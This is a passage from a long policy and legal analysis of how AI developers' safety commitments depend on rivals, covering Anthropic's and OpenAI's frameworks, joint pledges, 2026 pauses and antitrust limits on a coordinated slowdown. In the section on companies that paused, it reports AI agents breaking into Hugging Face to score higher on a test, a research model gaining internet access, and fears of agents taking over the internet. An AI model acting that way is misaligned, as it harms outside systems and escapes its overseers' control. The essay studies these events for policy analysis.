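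The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ most for AI that can automate AI research. For such AI, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic's own plan is mostly a list of tasks, such as ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development and systematic tests of how its models behave, and it could finish them all without meeting that standard.

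Maryland's Democrats made much the same argument against reforming alone. But Virginia's Republicans had already drawn their map, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected rivals to make it too burdensome to keep, a scenario it concedes "has not yet arisen".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now release models whenever it finds its own arguments good enough. But he prefers that it retreat openly now rather than break the promise silently later or change the policy just before a release. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone, its rivals and the public are better off knowing.

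Other, less forgiving critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a public statement of 18 November 2026. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

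This resembles Governor Hogan's charge of evasion against Maryland's Senate Bill 1023. The February decision alone doesn't establish whether Anthropic was being evasive, because a sincere company could also have dropped the promise. The terms that replaced the promise are better evidence.

### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments related to competitors, and all three can only make Anthropic stricter.

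The first pledge applies when Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Under the second, Anthropic must have strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or are close to having one, can make strong safety arguments themselves. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and again delay if necessary.

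The third pledge is weaker. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply only when it is safely ahead or its competitors are careful. It has not promised to wait in a close race with at least one careless rival. The prisoner's dilemma gives a developer the most reason to cut corners in such a race.

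The second commitment also depends on what rivals do rather than what they have signed, so cautious developers that all adopted it could wait for each other indefinitely. Among five developers, it would bind the fifth only after the other four had become careful for some other reason.

Neither commitment to delay applies to today's ordinary releases. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have helped double the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the second test so that steady or slowing overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if the company estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says the threshold should capture runaway self-improvement, which steady progress does not suggest. This is defensible,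 but it means AI could be doing a large share of the research without either commitment applying.

Anthropic decides whether any of this has happened. According to the appendix, the company will often lack information about competitors and will have to use its "best judgment". The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision on risk. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the danger Anthropic's models add to what other developers already pose, they need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

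That procedure matters because it lets competitors' conduct make Anthropic less strict. If the risk across the industry is high, the company may still proceed by arguing that its own contribution is small. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. These disclosures are useful, and the extra approval means the two executives don't decide alone, but no outsider has to agree.

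### OpenAI's permission to relax

OpenAI's 2018 charter made a more generous promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would have judged the rival's values and prospects itself, so it could always conclude that no rival qualified.

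The company's more recent clause works in the other direction. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for dangerous abilities and which safeguards they require. The April 2025 update says "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival at the frontier releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

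The public admission is the strongest of the four conditions, because it would alert employees, regulators and other developers. The last condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but the least careful developer determines that level. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 on some scale and a rival released a dangerous system with safeguards that scored 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4 and still be more protective.

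The third condition is weak when several companies use it. Suppose a careless release adds ten units of risk, and each of four other developers would add one more by relaxing its own rules. Each could argue that one unit hardly changes the total, but together they would add four, increasing the risk from the first release by 40 per cent. Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure has the same flaw.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the sentence about rivals soon after it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the same update, objects more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", in part because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. If that is right, OpenAI may seldom need to invoke the sentence about rivals, since vague requirements already leave it room to relax its safeguards.

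OpenAI's rewrite of the framework could remove the clause or replace "may" with firmer wording. In May 2026 the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

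Google DeepMind has taken a vaguer position. Its Frontier Safety Framework, last revised in April 2026, lists capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm and recommends a level of security for each, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. When the company published the previous version in September 2025, its researchers wrote that the security recommendations were effective only if the whole industry adopted them, iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported. This is sensible because a thief who wants a dangerous model can steal it from the least secure company. But the statement does not specify what would prompt Google DeepMind to change its security, or promise to strengthen or relax it, so the company could later cite it to justify almost any security decision.

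### "We will if you do" and "we may stop if you don't"

The choice between the two kinds of clause matters when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which in AI is most of the time. When it does know, both clauses seem to set the same rule, which is that the company restrains itself if its rivals do and relaxes if they don't.

| What the company knows | Anthropic's clause on careful competitors | OpenAI's clause on careless ones |
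|---|---|---|
| All rivals are careful | Must match them, and delay if necessary | Keeps its own requirements |
| Too little to tell | No duty to delay | Keeps its own requirements |
| One has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | No duty to delay | May relax, under four conditions |

Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with an 80 per cent chance of being careful, and the evidence shows whether a given rival is careful only half the time. If the four cases are independent, all four rivals are careful about 41 per cent of the time, but the developer can prove this only 3 per cent of the time. A duty that requires proof of everyone's care would therefore almost never apply. If the developer instead keeps its standards until it can prove that a rival is careless, it keeps them 66 per cent of the time. The gap may be even larger in practice, because a public release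 is easier to observe than the quality of a company's internal safeguards.

On this comparison, OpenAI's clause has the better default because it starts with restraint and requires a justification for relaxing it, whereas Anthropic's second commitment imposes no duty to delay until a delay is justified. Anthropic does use the stronger verb, saying it "will" delay when its conditions are met, while OpenAI says only that it "may" adjust. Even a good default achieves little if the underlying requirements are weak.

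OpenAI's clause works like a compact's release clause, but OpenAI has no compact with its rivals. Illinois's bill released a state when a partner broke its promise. OpenAI can release itself because of the actions of a company that never promised anything, much as Virginia's amendment would have let the state redraw its map after any other state did so. One careless developer, perhaps a minor one in another country, can let every company with such a clause relax its standards. A better version would name the rivals that count and require the company to restore its standards once those rivals improved theirs. California's original trigger for its new map also had no provision for reversing the change.

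These clauses are also easy to change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version with a record of what changed, but it can do this on the day the change takes effect. A rival that had slowed down because it relied on the old text would then get no warning.

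Anthropic's policy includes two checks, but neither gives other developers any rights. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether the company has followed the main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. Employees can also report breaches anonymously, and if a report concerns the responsible officer's conduct, at least one board member must receive it.

The law applies only indirectly to clauses about rivals. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but Anthropic uses separate documents for requirements that differ from its own policy. OpenAI also published a separate framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet the new Californian and European rules. Clauses about rivals may therefore fall outside the text that a regulator can enforce. OpenAI has argued that "democratic governments — not private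 companies acting alone" must determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, but for now it decides whether a rival has given it reason to change its own rules.

### Promises made together

Developers have also signed pledges as a group. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

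The companies kept the publishing promise fairly well. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. Ten of them were among the original 16 companies, and the six missing include IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral. The list dates from at least seven months after the deadline, so it can't show how many companies published on time.

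It is easy to check whether a signatory has published a framework. The promise to hold back a dangerous model would be much harder to keep, and it did not depend on what the other signatories did. Anthropic's February 2026 change seems inconsistent with that promise, because the company now declines to commit on its own to the standards it thinks would keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic can reply that it still sets its own limits and may pause whenever it sees fit. Either way, signing together did not prevent one signatory from weakening its policy. The commitments set no penalty for doing so and did not release the others from their promises.

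Google DeepMind (2025) called the Seoul pledges an important step towards a collective effort, but the next pledges added little. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

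The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

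The Illinois compact required a great deal of its members, but it needed so many of them that it could never take effect. The Paris Call could go ahead without Google because it needed no particular signatories, but it requires little that a signatory would regret if Google did less. For example, a company has to test its models only where it thinks testing is appropriate, so it gives up little by signing. Shared alerts are more promising because they could give developers some of the evidence about each other that the clauses in their own pledges require, though the absence of Google and Meta is a serious gap for that purpose.

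### Companies that stopped by themselves

OpenAI paused some of its most important work several times in 2026, with no agreement and no promise from a rival. That is hard to reconcile with the view that competition makes restraint impossible.

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Axios reported that, around the same time, Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning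 that they did not reliably behave as their developers intended.

The third pause was broader. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

Each pause followed trouble with OpenAI's own models, not a rival's conduct, and those with known dates lasted two weeks or less. This fits the version of the game in which a reckless company endangers itself. A developer whose agents break into other companies' systems faces lawsuits and may lose control of its own computers, so it has a reason of its own to stop. The pauses are weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for months to prevent harm mainly to other people.

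The August pause was also a small test of whether restraint spreads, and Anthropic did not match it. According to Axios, Anthropic's position was that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. That may be true, but its policy did not oblige it to respond in any case, because one competitor's pause is far from strong evidence that all competitors are safe, and the commitment to copy a competitor's better protections does not require delay.

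On 30 November it emerged that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In June the company had argued that a pause by one developer would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The November pause is narrower than the one it discussed in June, because it delays general release without stopping development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls halting development "both infeasible and undesirable".

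Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers another reason for a company to go first. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is consistent with his account, although governments were also pressing for them. The mechanism probably works best for practices that are cheap to copy and attractive to staff, whereas a long delay to a profitable model is expensive and does not attract staff.

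Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Predictability matters to rivals as well as the public. Another developer could not have known in June that OpenAI would pause in August, or what would make it pause again, so it had no basis for planning its own pause.

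## The 2026 calls for a joint slowdown and the antitrust obstacle

Developers could make their pauses predictable by agreeing on them in advance. In the second half of 2026 several heads of AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees called for some kind of joint slowdown. But antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain competition, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks like one, even if the motive is safety.

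### From an open letter to a lawsuit

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Because the letter asked for a way to slow down later and not for a slowdown now, as he points out, signing it committed a company to very little.

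Others wanted the companies to start without the government. In early September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. The signatories still wanted government action but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

The most detailed proposal came on 12 September from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The July break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about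 controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could "greatly reduce" the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic can take only one of them alone. The company promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, whatever its rivals did. The other two steps are for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", and for their governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination among companies would be legally difficult, and he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

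Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

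On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and argue that a slowdown would make those subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

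The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down before they have an antitrust exemption. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or for an exemption, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The complaint also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as a sign of intent. The first inference seems unfair, because a company that wants to obey the law ought to ask what it allows. Altman's statement is more awkward for OpenAI, but it was about starting to give the public confidence in AI safety, which need not involve a slowdown. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this by early December.

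### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would ban most business contracts, because they all restrain trade a little. Courts therefore apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

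The agreement need not be written or even spoken. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to impose restrictions on rival cinemas. The distributors went along with its main demands. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to infer an agreement, because each distributor took part knowing that the plan depended on the others.

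Similar behavior alone is not enough to show an illegal agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a claim that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territories. Each company had its own reasons to stay out, and the plaintiffs had not alleged facts suggesting an agreement.

The AI case falls between these two. Amodei publicly addressed his rivals with a plan that needed their participation, and three of them replied. But praising a proposal doesn't commit a company to carrying it out, and Amodei's text left the limits on progress to be worked out later, with government support. The weeks of joint work that Lehane confirmed could help the plaintiffs more, depending on whether the companies were working on, for example, safety tests or a release schedule. The plaintiffs also sued only six days after the essay appeared, hardly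 enough time for subscribers to notice slower progress.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses that autumn were lawful if each company decided on its own. But an ordinary pause looks more suspicious once the companies have publicly discussed pausing together.

A developer that makes a conditional commitment, such as "we will slow down if our rivals do," is making the kind of offer that helps states escape the prisoner's dilemma, but antitrust officials may see it as an invitation to collude. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. On a public call with investors, its chief executive had described how the company would end a price war and warned that it would resume the war if its only rival did not go along. The FTC treated the statement as an unlawful invitation even though it did not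 allege that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled.

The comparison with promises about prices is limited because these promises concern safety. Still, an unconditional promise is legally safest but leaves the developer most exposed to its rivals. If the developer makes its promise conditional on what rivals do, it has more commercial protection, but the promise comes closer to being an agreement.

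### Why safety is a weak defence

Courts judge agreements in two main ways. Some kinds are illegal per se, meaning that the plaintiff need not prove harm and the defendants may not argue that the agreement was beneficial. Price fixing is the standard example, and courts treat a bare agreement to produce less similarly because it also raises prices. The Justice Department can also prosecute such agreements as crimes.

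Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

Safety is hard to use as a defense under this test because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do inferior work, making bridges and buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. It held that courts applying the rule of reason must decide whether an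 agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good. Justice Stevens wrote that an exception for dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

AI companies could argue that their case differs from the engineers'. The engineers restrained price competition and claimed that this would indirectly protect safety, whereas developers would be delaying the dangerous product itself. That makes the developers' safety argument more convincing, but not obviously more admissible. They would still be arguing that competition produces too much of something harmful, which is close to the engineers' argument.

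The better legal argument is that safety is part of a product's quality. Customers can't easily tell whether a model will leak private data or attack another company's computers, so common standards might help safer products win business. The Court left room for this argument in 1978 by accepting that professional rules can sometimes promote competition. But the argument covers only dangers that customers care about, which makes it hardest to apply to the worst risks. If a model helps a criminal make a weapon, the victims will mostly be people who never bought the model, and the criminal may regard the missing safeguard as an advantage.

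### Three agreements developers might make

Felstead lists several ways in which AI developers could cooperate, from sharing reports of accidents to pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. The legal risk varies greatly among them. The table applies the doctrine above to three possible agreements, and the assessments are estimates, since no court has decided a case like this:

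| Agreement | What each developer promises | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing standards | To run the same safety tests | Rule of reason; usually lawful |
| Common minimum before release | Not to release a model that fails them | Rule of reason; uncertain |
| Joint limit on training | Not to train beyond an agreed pace | Possibly illegal per se; hard to defend in any case |

Under the testing agreement, each company would still decide when to release its models and what to charge. OpenAI and Anthropic already tested each other's models in 2025, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies as well as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, have an arrangement for sharing safety information. The main legal danger is that companies would exchange other information too. If engineers comparing test results also learn when a rival will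 finish its next model, the companies can coordinate their releases without an explicit agreement.

Standards can also keep out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies feared that a fire-safety association would approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. They recruited 230 people to join and vote, and the proposal lost by 394 to 390. Although the companies had raised a genuine issue, that burning plastic might be dangerous, the Supreme Court refused them the immunity that protects lobbying, and the jury's verdict against them stood. AI developers would be safer from antitrust claims if an independent body wrote their tests and smaller companies could take part.

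Requiring models to meet a common minimum test standard before release restrains competition directly, because customers may have to wait for a model that one company would otherwise have sold them. If the tests are objective and each company applies them to its own models, a court would probably use the rule of reason. The plaintiffs' best argument would be that the companies could publish the test results instead, which is less restrictive and lets customers decide for themselves. That is a good argument when a model sometimes gives bad tax advice, but letting customers decide does not protect a hospital from a model that can break into its systems. After the engineers' case, however, the companies might not be allowed to defend the standard on that ground.

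Enforcement would increase the antitrust risk. If developers agreed to cut off suppliers or customers of a company that released a failing model, they would be organising a group boycott, which courts have often condemned. Members of a compact can release each other from their duties after a breach without permission from a rival's customers. Developers would also face less antitrust risk with a simple release clause.

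The joint limit on training is the most useful of the three for a slowdown and the hardest to defend. It most resembles an agreement to restrict output, the first antitrust concern that Felstead lists. The companies could object that training is research, not a product on sale, and that courts should not condemn an unfamiliar arrangement without studying it. Even if a court agreed and applied the rule of reason, the companies would still have to explain how slower improvement helps competition. Gaining time to make the models safe is a good reason for a slowdown, but it does little to show that a slowdown helps competition.

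A pause that begins only when a test reveals a specific danger would be easier to justify than a permanent limit. It would be shorter, and the companies could tie its length to the time needed to fix the problem.

Losing an antitrust lawsuit might cost less than it sounds, even though successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and a jury found that a slowdown made the service worth 5 per cent less for a year, their loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. A large AI company might accept paying that to avoid a disaster. It would find it harder to ignore the threat of prosecution or an injunction, which would end the agreement.

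### Asking for permission

Antitrust law allows companies to lobby together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to railroads that campaigned jointly for laws to hurt the trucking industry. The July letter asks the government to act, so it should be lawful by itself. But this immunity does not cover what companies do while they wait for an answer.

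Official encouragement doesn't protect them either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Court replied that officials who "winked at" the scheme could not make it legal. So neither the letter on the New York Assembly's website nor President Trump's accord with six AI companies would excuse a private agreement to slow down. A state can shield companies from federal antitrust law only if it adopts the restraint as its own policy and actively supervises it.

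The easiest protection to get is an opinion from an antitrust agency. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may reply in a business review letter that it does not intend to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Anthropic asked for general guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2024. Felstead thinks uncertainty alone may deter companies from cooperating, even where the law would allow it. The agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024.

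The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, put a question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One suggested that the agencies give "prompt (!)" answers to requests for review letters. Another, citing the engineers' case, warned against letting officials weigh safety against competition. The Chamber quotes only seven anonymous answers and doesn't say how many it received, so the answers are useful as arguments but are a poor measure of opinion in the profession.

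A review letter would suit shared testing well, but it would be much less useful for a joint limit on training because it states only one agency's current intentions. The Justice Department could change its mind. Subscribers or state attorneys general could still sue, and the four plaintiffs in *Buist* did not need the government's help to do so.

The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute about a waiver suggests. That seems right for research and testing. A 1984 law, since extended to production and standards bodies, makes lawful cooperation less risky, though it does not legalise cartels. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government.

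Only Congress can create a full exemption from antitrust law. Felstead proposes modelling one on existing laws about sharing information and joint research. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would exempt AI companies when they share information about threats. Such a law would settle most doubts about accident reports, but as Mills describes the bill, it would not let companies agree on how fast to train.

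The Defense Production Act of 1950 provides a broader model. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for actions within the agreement's terms. Officials must find that no less anticompetitive method would work, and they oversee the meetings. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI could let developers jointly limit training while keeping them from discussing prices.

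An exemption looks politically unlikely. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to the headline, the administration sees the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to gain protection from competitors. If the request was as broad as Law360 reports, it went well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had described in September.

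### A rule imposed on everyone

If a law requires every developer to wait, developers don't have to agree with one another to do so. The subscribers suing the companies accept this, and one of the Chamber's experts recommends such regulation instead of an antitrust exemption. Such a law would also make a conditional commitment unnecessary, as a federal redistricting law would for states.

The government has already delayed some releases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials judged its abilities similar. These decisions applied to particular models and gave other developers no general rule to plan around.

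Anthropic had published proposals for federal legislation in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that requiring developers to describe their safety practices was no longer enough, and that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong. In November Amodei set out a plan with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. The plan would let the government block risky training and have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

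The effect of the wait depends on how fast AI is improving itself. Suppose each new model is much stronger than the last and does most of the work of building its successor. If that work takes 120 days, a 60-day wait reduces the number of new models from about three a year to two. If it takes 30 days, the same wait reduces the number from about twelve to four. A fixed delay slows a fast developer much more than a slow one, which is sensible if runaway improvement is the main danger. The real reduction would be smaller, though, because the developer could still use its older models during the wait.

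Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for the length of the wait, because if 90 days isn't enough to find out whether a model is safe, a developer could comply with the rule and still go ahead with a dangerous one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself. Large companies can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, but a wait that applies only to much stronger models would mainly restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. Judging the charge would require knowing which developers the law covered and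 what compliance would cost the smallest of them.

### Congress's consent to compacts and the government's permission to firms

States and companies both sometimes need government approval before they can make agreements with their rivals. Under the Supreme Court's current reading of the Compact Clause, most state compacts are valid without a vote in Congress, but an agreement among AI developers remains subject to antitrust law if Congress does nothing.

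| If the parties are | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Congress does nothing | Most compacts are valid | Antitrust law applies |
| Congress approves | The compact may become federal law | The exemption protects whatever it covers |
| Only an agency approves | Usually irrelevant | The agency probably won't sue, but others can |

The law professor Michael Greve thinks the courts have been too generous to the states. His *Compacts, Cartels, and Congressional Consent* (2003) argues that states can form cartels much as companies do, at the expense of other states and their citizens, and that the consent requirement exists partly to stop them. One of his main examples is the 1998 tobacco settlement, which Congress never approved. Forty-six states ended their lawsuits against the largest cigarette companies in return for huge annual payments, which smokers largely financed through higher prices.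 The states also passed laws that made it harder for smaller manufacturers to undercut the companies that had settled.

The tobacco settlement shows why a government's signature on an agreement does not guarantee that the public benefits. Similarly, parties compete for seats as companies compete for customers, and a redistricting compact that balances each party's losses could become a deal to divide up safe seats. That would protect both parties' politicians and leave voters in every member state with less choice. The Illinois bill guarded against this by forbidding its commissions to consider where incumbents lived.

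Greve's argument therefore weakens but does not remove the contrast between public-spirited states and self-interested firms. Voters can replace the legislators who approve a bad compact, and courts can read its text, but an AI company's customers have no vote on what its chief executive agrees with a rival. That difference supports requiring companies to get permission first. It also suggests that a good permission would include published terms, an official who attends the meetings, and an expiry date so that the companies have to justify the agreement again.

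### Why officials distrust the companies

A slowdown could be profitable even if it made nobody safer. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and much of the expense comes from keeping up with rivals. If all developers trained less often, each could save money and sell its existing models for longer. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the benefit of mutual restraint came from avoiding a disaster, but companies may also benefit at the expense of customers, who would pay the same for a product that improves more slowly. A company's willingness to join is then weak evidence that it cares about safety.

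The leading developer has an additional motive to seek a slowdown, because it can preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but accept that safety talks could go ahead under a proper structure.

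In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust fumes. The carmakers had presented their joint work as cooperation on a public problem, but the government said its purpose was to ensure that no company installed the equipment before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers that pooled their safety research could similarly agree that none of them would adopt an expensive safeguard first.

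Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also questions the companies' sincerity, because they are asking for more regulation and for antitrust exemptions at the same time. The two requests are compatible, since a company might want a temporary agreement until Congress passes a law. But companies that had their exemption might lobby less hard for the law, especially if it would be stricter than their own agreement. An exemption that ended on a fixed date, whether or not Congress had acted, would give them a reason to keep lobbying for the law.

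## Who would have to join an agreement among AI developers

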